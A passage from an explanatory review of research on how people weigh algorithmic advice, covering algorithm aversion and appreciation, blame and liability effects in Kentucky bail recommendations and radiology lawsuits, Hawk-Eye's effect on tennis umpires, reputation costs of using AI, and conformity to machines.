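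Beliefs about learning could also explain some of the harshness. Participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can reasonably expect a person to stop making an error and a model to keep making it. The belief was wrong here, because participants barely improved in the second study even though they all got feedback on their forecasts. Their average error was 29.1 points in the first stage and 28.6 in the second.

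Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain people's bets, though. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the largest study, even among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that their confidence scale may not have captured people's disdain for a model they had seen err, or that people's confidence means less before they have seen any results. Their data can't show which explanation is right.

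*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 follow-up by the same team, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. This looks more like a wish for some control than a judgement about accuracy, since a tiny adjustment can do little to correct a large error. The researchers again inferred the motive from people's choices.

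### The same advice with a different label

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the other direction. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, so they could truthfully describe it as coming either from other people or from an algorithm. People gave it more weight when the label said "algorithm":

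| Task | Participants | Labelled as an algorithm | Labelled as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

This tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than on the same advice from a person is called algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would favour human advice by 14 percentage points.

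Logg and colleagues did not measure emotion either. They did measure how comfortable people were with numbers, and in the photograph task the more numerate participants gave the algorithm more weight, which is consistent with a belief that calculation works well for such tasks. The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants, so the results don't show whether people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor.

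The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's errors, and in Dietvorst's studies the people who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues checked this by giving 403 people the airline task without any results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distaste for machines may therefore be people's preference for their own opinions, which also makes them discount advice from humans.

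The two papers also used different measures. In most of Logg's experiments, participants could move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's participants had to pick one forecaster. An all-or-nothing choice can make a small loss of confidence look like a rejection. If a person picks whichever forecaster she would give more weight to, a fall in the model's weight from 0.52 to 0.48 is enough to reverse her choice.

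### Errors, tasks, stakes and expertise

In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) studied trust in algorithmic financial advisers before and after an error. In their first experiment, 189 people preferred an algorithmic adviser to a human one before seeing any mistakes. In the second, with 294 people and three rounds of advice, one wrong recommendation cut trust substantially, and an explanation afterwards restored it. People who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. The second experiment varied whether the advice was accurate, not whether it came from a human, so it doesn't show whether people lose more trust in a machine than in a human after an error. Han and Ko measured trust, satisfaction and the intention to rely on the adviser, not emotions such as anger or fear.

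The type of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI would seem in each setting and how much the task called for treating someone as an individual. According to MIT's Sloan School of Management, people preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise they tended to prefer humans. Beliefs about competence and suitability can therefore explain much of the conflict between results without any appeal to emotion. But the studies differ in many other ways, and the ratings came from coders, not participants.

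Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers had a modest average aversion to AI, 0.21 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had dealt with the human alternative would react more favourably than one who had dealt with AI about 56% of the time. The size of the aversion varied with the setting, the label given to the AI and the study design, and consumers' attitudes were changing fast. The findings cover consumers rather than people who review AI output, and a patient who dislikes being assessed by a machine may have quite different reasons from a doctor who ignores its output.

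Higher stakes seem to make people more averse to algorithms, though the evidence is mixed. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) told 143 German students that an algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and a human expert 60%. Each student chose one of them for a single service and received €4 if it succeeded. In the grave scenarios (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files), 49.3% chose the human, compared with 29.2% in the trivial ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts). The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would think harder when more was at stake. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people read about an algorithm's error, which found no effect from the seriousness of the consequences.

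This design addresses the competence explanation better than most. The students knew the odds, and a draw from a pack of cards decided the outcome, so choosing the human could not improve their chances. That choice lowered their expected payment by 40 cents, from €2.80 (70% of €4) to €2.40 (60%). But 40 cents is little to give up to express the view that a doctor should read a scan, and no patient's health depended on the choice. The students rated how serious each scenario was, not how afraid or uneasy it made them, so their choices might reflect fear, a moral principle, or a habit of trusting doctors that they didn't set aside for a card game.

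Logg and colleagues' last experiment compared how 301 online participants and 70 US national security professionals used advice when forecasting events, such as whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by a certain date. The online participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than people's, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'. The most likely explanation is that the professionals were confident in their own judgement, since they were almost as dismissive of human forecasters. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may ignore an algorithm's score for the same reason, even if she has no feelings about software.

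### Caution and regret

Choices and weights reveal little about how a person reached a decision. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) examined how long people took to decide. Two groups of 46 people recruited online, none of them selected for medical training, judged X-rays of limbs that might be broken. Each image came with advice, "fractured" or "not fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was labelled as coming from AI in one block of trials and from people in the other. Those people were described as other participants in the first experiment and as trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right about 60 to 65% of the time.

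People took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. To find out why, van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence for "agree" and evidence for "disagree" build up side by side until one reaches a bar, the amount of evidence a person wants before answering. This bar is different from the level of risk at which a loan officer refuses. A slow response could mean that evidence built up slowly, that it started further from the bar, or that the bar was higher. They concluded that people set a higher bar for AI advice, which usually means they are trying to avoid mistakes.

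The first experiment supports this fairly well. The model's estimated probability that people were more cautious with AI advice ranged from 82% to 99%, depending on the kind of trial and response. The second experiment gives only weak support, with a range of 31% to 83%. The extra caution changed few answers. In the first experiment, people agreed equally often with AI and with other participants. In the second, when the limb was healthy and the advice correctly said so, they agreed with the radiologists 92% of the time and with AI 88%. People's general tendency to agree with the advice, whatever it was, had an effect 5 to 30 times as large as the difference between advisers.

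Van Maanen and colleagues inferred caution from response times and didn't ask participants how they felt. The caution might have reflected unease about machines or just uncertainty about how accurate this one was. In the first experiment, a coding error also made the human advice slightly more accurate than the AI advice (67% against 64%).

Regret is one of the few emotions that researchers have measured directly in this setting. It is the pain of thinking that a different choice of one's own would have turned out better, while disappointment concerns events outside one's control. Economists proposed in the early 1980s that people anticipate regret and choose partly to avoid it. A reviewer might therefore reject a machine's advice because she expects to regret following it if it turns out to be wrong.

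Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, tested whether people regret following a machine more or less than following a person. Their 212 participants imagined buying airline tickets, a winter jacket and shares, with advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every purchase went badly. Half the participants read that they had followed advice that proved wrong, and half that they had rejected advice that proved right. They then answered questions about regret and disappointment, and said whether they would take the same adviser's advice next time.

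Whether the adviser was an AI or an expert made no overall difference to either emotion. Regret after following bad advice averaged 4.10 out of 5 for the algorithm and 3.96 for the expert. After rejecting good advice, it averaged 3.93 for the algorithm and 4.07 for the expert. Neither gap was statistically significant. Yet people were more willing to go back to the expert (3.00 out of 5) than to the algorithm (2.71). This was the only experiment here that measured both these emotions and future reliance. Beliefs about the two advisers could explain the preference for the expert.

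The null result is uncertain, however. The stories were imaginary, and the questions meant to measure each emotion agreed poorly with one another (reliability ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), which can hide a real difference. Willingness to return to the adviser differed much more, at 1.95 after following advice and 3.75 after rejecting it, but this gap is weak evidence about regret because the followed advice had turned out to be wrong and the rejected advice right.

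Participants in these stories always learned how the other choice would have turned out. The loan officer usually doesn't. She finds out when a borrower defaults, but if she refuses an applicant, she never learns whether he would have repaid. She can therefore learn from regret about only one of her two possible mistakes, and if she anticipates that regret, she will start refusing applicants at lower levels of risk. She also hears about the defaults the model failed to predict but not about the good borrowers she turned away because of its score. If this makes her lose confidence in the score, she may come to think it too lenient when it is in fact too strict. That could happen even if she had no feelings about the machine and didn't fear her supervisor's reaction.

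## Blame, liability and reputation

A loan officer and her supervisor find out which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that bail judges and mental health staff face the same imbalance, because only their lenient decisions can turn out visibly wrong. People in that position who want to avoid blame have a reason to be harsh, whatever they believe about the risk. An algorithmic recommendation can change how much blame a mistake brings, so it can change their decision even if it doesn't change what they believe about the risk.

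### How blame enters a bail decision

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides how the defendant can get out of jail before trial. She may demand money, in which case a defendant who can't pay stays in jail, or she may release him without it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models a judge who picks whichever option she expects to cost her less. If she demands money, she may bear the cost of having jailed someone. If she doesn't, she may bear the cost of misconduct, which means that the defendant misses court or that police arrest him again. Albright assumes that misconduct costs the judge nothing if she had demanded money, because her strictness then looks justified. The judge therefore demands money when

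c(detention) / c(misconduct) < P(misconduct) / P(detention)

Here c is a cost to the judge and P is a probability. P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who has to pay ends up in jail.

Suppose a judge loses 1 unit if a defendant is detained and 10 if he is released and commits misconduct, and that demanding money bail leads to detention with probability 0.4. Her expected loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if she demands money and 10 times his risk of misconduct if she releases him without it. The two are equal at a risk of 4%, so she demands money above that. Now suppose the state recommends release for defendants like this one. If he misses court, she can point to the recommendation, which halves the blame she receives and reduces her loss from 10 to 5. She now demands money only above a risk of 8%. She therefore releases a defendant with a 6% risk, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

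The loan officer's rule in the first section had the same form, but it could include harm to anybody, while Albright's model includes only consequences for the judge. McKay describes a Kentucky man who could not pay the $7,500 that a judge demanded in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Albright's model counts those 83 days only to the extent that they trouble the judge.

### Kentucky's recommendations

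Courts often get predictions and recommendations at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one changed decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. Its risk tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of booking, a court officer called a judge to describe the case and could mention the risk level. The judge decided within a few minutes.

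In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. The checklist used to assess risk stayed the same, and judges could already hear each defendant's risk level. If a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, this one should have had no effect. If it also takes some of the blame off judges, they should have released more low- and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

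Albright's data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Afterwards, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly 50%.

She also compared defendants whose scores were close to the cut-off but who got different recommendations. After the law, defendants with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those with 14. Part of that gap was unrelated to the recommendation, because defendants just below the cut-off also had a milder label and fewer past felony convictions. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% release rate among defendants with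 14 points.

The law also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional. This may have inflated the estimate, because some judges may have reacted to a level they had previously ignored. Albright estimated how often judges had already used the level by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to a label equally strongly whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still a 30 to 40% increase in lenient bail. The 80% is rough because it depends on less than three months of data from before the law.

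A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people who faced only a misdemeanour charge and scored zero on the checklist. A judge needs little help from a checklist to see that such people are low risk, yet lenient bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points in this group too, from 66%.

### Was it blame?

These results strongly suggest that recommendations do more than inform people. It is less certain that they worked by reducing blame, since Albright did not measure what judges feared.

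A rival explanation is that demanding money took more effort, because a judge who wanted it from a low- or moderate-risk defendant now had to give the officer a reason. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even that was extra work in a call that lasted only minutes. In the model, if this effort is worth 0.4 units to the judge, the burden of demanding money rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and her threshold goes up to 8%, exactly as it did when the blame halved. Bail decisions alone therefore can't show whether effort or blame was responsible. The effort can't have been a great obstacle, though. Adding 15 points to 31% gives 46% of defendants not asked for money, so judges were still demanding it from about half of the people whom the state wanted released.

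Judges may also have thought they ought to follow the legislature. Their earlier decisions implied a cut-off of 4 points, but the state chose 14. That choice set a policy on how much risk to accept to keep people out of jail, and deferring to it could also move a judge's threshold, even if she gave no thought to her own reputation.

A third possibility is that judges learned something from the recommendation. They heard "moderate" but not the chance of misconduct it stood for, and the state's recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants seems to imply that the chance is fairly small. The misdemeanour cases count against this explanation, because judges had little to learn about those defendants.

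Albright's evidence for the role of blame in particular is mostly anecdotal. Judges in New York told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and part of the complaint was that the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. She also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame is probably part of the explanation.

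Recommendations also seem to have mattered outside Kentucky. In a study of US immigration detention that Albright discusses, David Hausman found that release rates halved after the agency's software stopped recommending release. But the software's predictions changed at the same time, so his study can't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

### When departing from the advice costs more

Albright's judge gains protection by following a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) instead assume that a mistake brings an extra loss, on top of the ordinary one, if the reviewer made it against the recommendation. The reviewer in their model chooses between a safe action, such as refusing a loan, and a risky one, such as granting it.

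The loan officer counts a default as 3 and a lost customer as 1, so she refuses a loan when she thinks the risk of default is above 25%. Suppose the software recommends refusal, and she expects a default after an override to be 4 units worse for her than usual. Her threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%. If she believes the risk is 20%, she refuses a loan she would have made without the recommendation.

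McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two sources for the extra loss, one of which is an audit or other inquiry into what went wrong. A doctor who harms a patient after ignoring a guideline has more to explain than one who followed it. This pressure is uneven, because a doctor who orders an unnecessary test against advice is rarely sued.

The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. If the reviewer measures each outcome against what would have happened had she followed the recommendation, a default after an override is a loss of 3, and a successful loan is a gain of 1. Counting losses double turns the 3 into a 6 and gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 6), or 14%. When the software recommends lending, the same habit doubles the cost of refusing a good applicant, and the threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. The two sources therefore give different predictions:

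| Source of the extra loss | Threshold if the software recommends refusing | Threshold if it recommends lending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Fear of an inquiry after a default | 12.5% | 25% |
| Loss aversion | 14% | 40% |

In Kentucky, the recommendation was the lenient option. Judges don't face inquiries for setting money bail needlessly, so fear of an inquiry if they departed from the recommendation would not have made them more lenient. Loss aversion could have, and Albright suggests that the state's recommendation could have done so by taking away blame that judges would otherwise have borne.

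Whatever its source, the extra loss makes people follow recommendations too often and make too little use of what they know themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a judge and a machine each hold a number between 0 and 1 that the other can't see, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge working alone is wrong in 25% of cases. If the machine recommends detention whenever its own number is above one half, and she uses the advice sensibly, she is wrong in 12.5%. If she is too afraid ever to depart from a recommendation to detain, she is wrong in about 19%. That is still better than having no advice, but McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings every possible recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation.

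They offer two remedies. A designer can make the software less likely to give the recommendation that people fear to contradict, even in some cases where the machine acting alone would choose that action. Or the software can return "don't know" in borderline cases, which frees the reviewer to use her own information where the machine has least to add. If "don't know" carries no extra loss, some version of this second design always does at least as well as the better of the human and the machine alone. But the theory assumes that reviewers know how the software chooses its recommendations and interpret them correctly, and Green and Chen's participants could not tell when a model was more accurate than they were. The paper has no data on people, so the size of the extra loss is unknown.

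### What mock jurors hold against a radiologist

Fear of blame is harder to dismiss because people do assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the case that 652 of them read, it was a brain bleed, and for the other 682 it was lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI system had also examined the scan and had either missed the abnormality too or found it.

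Some of those who read about an AI system also learned its error rate. Where the AI had missed the abnormality, they read that 1% of the scans it calls clear do contain one. Where the AI had found it, they read that half of the scans it flags are in fact clear. Everyone then decided whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. The shares who sided with the patient, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports them, were:

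| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Each group had about 130 people, so gaps of less than about 12 points could easily be chance. The penalty for missing what the AI found was larger, at 17 points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist no clear protection unless jurors knew how rarely the AI was wrong when it found nothing, and even then the benefit was convincing only for the bleed. These results don't fit well with the idea that following a recommendation shifts blame. A state legislature may protect people from blame better than hospital software does.

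Bernstein thinks people tend to imagine AI as nearly perfect, so a radiologist who disagrees with it looks careless until they learn otherwise. The effect of the 50% figure is odd, though, because if half of the scans the AI flags show a bleed, a flag is a very good reason to look again, and a radiologist who overrides one needs strong evidence. Jurors seem to have taken the number as a sign that the machine was unreliable rather than as the chance that this patient was bleeding.

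To estimate how much the penalty should change what a radiologist does, suppose he orders a further scan whenever he thinks the risk of a bleed is above 2%, which means he counts a miss as 49 times as bad as a needless scan. If a miss were bad only because he might lose in court, a flag from the AI would make it about 30% worse (72.9 / 56.3) and lower his threshold to about 1.6%. This small change would be larger if a flag in the records also made patients more likely to sue, or if radiologists think juries are harsher than they are.

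The participants judged a short written story without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Like real jurors, but unlike the radiologist, they knew that the abnormality was there. The radiologist's working routine affected judgments in a 2026 follow-up. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 53% found him at fault if he had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, compared with nearly 75% otherwise. Following AI advice can also increase a doctor's legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note that legal scholars expect doctors to be more exposed to lawsuits if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care.

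### Umpires whom a machine can overrule

Professional tennis shows how people behave when a machine can expose their mistakes in front of a crowd. Hawk-Eye uses cameras to track a ball and predict where it landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm. From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call. Hawk-Eye's answer appeared on a large screen and overruled the umpire if the two disagreed. Unlike the loan officer, umpires had no advice to follow or reject, because the machine reviewed their calls after they made them.

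Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, compared 109 men's matches from before the change with 589 from after it, which was possible because Hawk-Eye had already been recording matches for television. Before the change, umpires were wrong on 13.9% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Their mistake rate then fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%, but the standard error was 0.7 points, so the fall could be due to chance.

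The shift in the kind of mistake is much clearer. Of the balls that landed within 20 mm of a line, umpires called 42.8% in before the change and 49% afterwards. They made fewer mistakes on balls that were just in, but their mistake rate on balls that were just out rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about a third.

The reason is that a wrong "out" call disrupts play more than a wrong "in" call. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in, play continues, and a player who successfully challenges the call wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which can't be resumed. The umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which often infuriates one of the players. Almog and colleagues fitted a model in which umpires weigh the effort of paying attention against the consequences of mistakes. They estimate that umpires came to care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out.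 By the threshold rule, an umpire who minded both mistakes equally would call a ball out when at least 50% sure, and with this extra weight she would need to be about 58% sure (1.37 / 2.37).

Career concerns don't seem to explain why umpires called more balls in, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them during these years. Public exposure of their mistakes doesn't explain much either, since television commentators already had Hawk-Eye's results before 2006. A wrong "out" did players less harm than before, because they could now get the point replayed, but it was worse for the umpire, who saw the correction on a screen and then faced an argument. Officials did not tell umpires to call more balls in, and the shift took more than a year to appear fully, as one would expect if umpires gradually learned which mistakes were most unpleasant for them.

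The comparison is limited because only seven tournaments come from the earlier period and almost all the later ones used the system, so something else about those years could have contributed. The study also included no matches in which a human with a video screen overruled the umpire, so it can't show whether people mind a machine's correction more than a person's. But the shift appears where one would expect it from the rules. A lender that reviews only the overrides that end in default would create a similar imbalance for its loan officers.

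### Looking as if one needs the machine

So far, fear of blame has mostly led people to follow recommendations. Concern for reputation can also make them less willing to do so if their colleagues can see how often they agree with the machine.

Almog, the lead researcher on the tennis study, tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 experienced freelancers on the job site Upwork to sort images into categories for $10 (*Barriers to AI Adoption*, 2026). They gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The workers knew that a personnel specialist would evaluate them and that the best 30% would get a second job at double the pay. They also knew the specialist had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's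 answer.

Workers switched to the algorithm's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because observed workers turned down some good advice. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. Telling a third group that the specialist already knew of their strong record on the site didn't help.

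Almog then let workers choose whether the firm's public feedback on their profiles would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, the share choosing confidence more than doubled. They seem to have worried about looking as if they didn't trust themselves. The worry was realistic, because when Almog rehired some of the workers to rate others, with pay that depended on the accuracy of the person they ended up with, they rated people lower for using the AI. Adopting three more recommendations lowered a worker's ratings slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

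This is the best evidence in this section that reputation itself reduces reliance, because Almog assigned visibility at random and the workers believed they were doing an ordinary job. A loan officer's reliance may therefore depend on which figures her supervisor sees. She has a reason to follow the score if he sees only the defaults that followed an override. But if he sees that she agrees with the score 98% of the time, she has a reason to override it occasionally to show that she is thinking, and some of those overrides will be mistakes.

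Other experiments test how people judge others for using AI at all. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four with 4,439 people, mostly about generative tools such as chatbots. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes all four. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary software dashboard at work. Those who imagined using the AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to mention it. In the second, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees and judged employees who had help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who had the same help from a colleague or no help. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

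In the third experiment, participants acting as managers chose between job candidates, and their own pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who often used it tended to prefer daily users. In the fourth, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users were judged slightly more favourably than non-users. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the penalty also disappears when the person judging uses AI often.

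The penalty may therefore shrink as more people use these tools. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) makes the related point that once AI is standard practice, colleagues learn little about someone from their use of it and respond more to the quality of the work. Meanwhile, people have a reason not to disclose their use. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in which people placed less trust in those who admitted using AI. A caseworker who privately asks a chatbot about a file may leave no trace, and her manager can't check advice that he doesn't know she received.

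These results may not carry over to risk scores. People usually choose to use a chatbot, so an observer can take it as a sign of character, but the loan officer didn't choose to have a score on her screen. How often she agrees with it can still reveal something about her, so the Upwork experiment is closer to her situation than the ratings of imaginary employees.

She might also take the score as a comment on her own ability. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira on a similar situation, in which a professional's client seeks a second opinion. In each experiment, roughly 180 to 300 adults read that they had given a client advice, about investments or travel for example, and that the client had then also consulted either an AI system or another human adviser. Participants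 were less motivated to keep working with a client who had consulted AI, and they rated that client as less competent and less warm, even when the client had used AI only for background information.

Spassova and Palmeira suggest that the comparison itself is insulting, because advisers think AI is far less capable than a trained professional. An experienced loan officer could feel the same when her employer puts a score beside her judgement, and resentment might make her less willing to use the score. That is a guess, since the insult in these experiments came from a client, not an employer. All four experiments relied on imagined situations, and only the first used people with real experience as advisers. The researchers also measured what participants thought of the client, not what they did with the AI's advice.

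## Conformity to machines, and chatbots that sound like people

So far, the social pressure on the loan officer has come from people, such as a supervisor who counts her defaults or a colleague who sees how often she agrees with the score. The score might also influence her the way a group of people would. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied conformity, in which people change their answers to match a group's. Their work helps show how much of a group's influence a machine could have.

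### Two reasons to agree with a group

In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put one participant in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a target line. The answer was obvious, but in some rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer, and participants agreed with them about a third of the time. When a single helper gave the right answer, the rate dropped to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). The basic result has held up. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 repetition in which 59% of 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed at least once.

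In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people treat the answers of others as evidence. Under normative influence, they agree in order to be accepted or to avoid rejection. Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, so normative influence probably explains much of his result. One way to test this is to let people answer in private, where those who only gave in to the group should return to their own answers.

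If the loan officer raises her estimate from 30% to 40% because the model may be using information she doesn't have, its influence is informational. If she still thinks the applicant should get the loan but refuses it to avoid being the only one who disagrees, the influence is normative. Informational influence does harm only when people overrate the source, but normative influence can make their decisions worse even when they have judged the source correctly.

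### Whether a machine can make people fear rejection

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experiments on how people deal with machines, found that people respond less emotionally and socially to machines than to other people. In one experiment, people who delegated a task to an algorithm enjoyed a good result less, and were less angry about a bad one, than people who delegated it to a person. In games about sharing money, participants gave less to computers and felt less guilty about exploiting them. People were also more willing to lie to a computer about a coin toss, and more willing to tell a computer about violence by a partner. The last two results bear directly on normative influence, which depends on caring what the other party thinks.

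People do respond to machines socially, though. Chugunova and Sele also describe experiments in which participants applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned their favours, and refused to knock down a robot's tower when the robot "sobbed". When asked, most participants in the early computer experiments denied treating the machine socially. The review appeared in August 2020, before people could hold long conversations with chatbots. Chugunova and Sele may also have missed some studies, because they found most of them by following references and searching journals by hand.

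Versions of Asch's experiment that used robots gave mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one team that found no significant conformity to robots, another that found it, and a third that found it in children while adults tended to resist. Chugunova and Sele cite an experiment in which people conformed to robots about as often as to humans, but only until the robots made mistakes and lost their trust. That pattern looks more like informational than normative influence. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a 2026 study of students and a robot that gave a wrong answer in mathematics, cites research in which normative influence was more common towards humans, while informational influence was similar for computers, robots and humans.

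Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds at once in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*. They asked 60 people on Mechanical Turk to play a junior doctor choosing between two illnesses. Participants learned one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three colleagues, some human and some AI. The researchers told them that the symptom and each colleague were right two times in three. Each piece of evidence therefore doubles the odds of the illness it points to. If the symptom and one colleague agree, the odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

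The researchers then estimated how heavily participants weighted each kind of evidence, with a weight of 1 meaning that they treated it as exactly as reliable as it was. Participants gave human colleagues a weight of 1.00, AI colleagues 0.87 and the symptom 1.41. For a source that is right 67% of the time, a weight of 0.87 amounts to treating it as if it were right 65% of the time, and a weight of 1.41 as if it were right 73% of the time. The difference between human and AI colleagues was easier to see when the evidence was evenly balanced. Participants followed the symptom 69% of the time when one human supported it and two AI systems contradicted it, but 57% when one AI system supported it and two humans contradicted it.

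Zhong and colleagues call the extra weight participants gave to humans normative, because humans and AI had the same stated accuracy. That stretches the term, since the colleagues in the study were imaginary and couldn't approve or disapprove of anyone. Participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as stated. The evidence that humans and AI had similar informational influence is also limited, because the sample was only large enough to rule out a big difference. In a further study the researchers varied how accurate the imaginary colleagues were, and the human advantage disappeared.

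### Moral dilemmas with a crowd or a computer

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports both spoken and private answers, which could separate the two influences. Its 165 participants, in Russia, answered 18 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six people who were working for the researchers and all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard a robotic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system, but an assistant was playing recordings. One of these groups heard only an answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two of ethical reasoning. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the six people or the voice favoured an answer that most people would reject. Participants answered aloud and then privately on a form.

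In the video call, 56% of the spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave bare answers. This is what one would expect if participants felt normative pressure from people and almost none from the machine. One participant who had heard the bare AI answers asked an interviewer, "what is AI going to do to me?" A questionnaire about feelings didn't show the same contrast. Participants' mood got slightly worse during the task, by about the same amount in every group, including those who answered alone.

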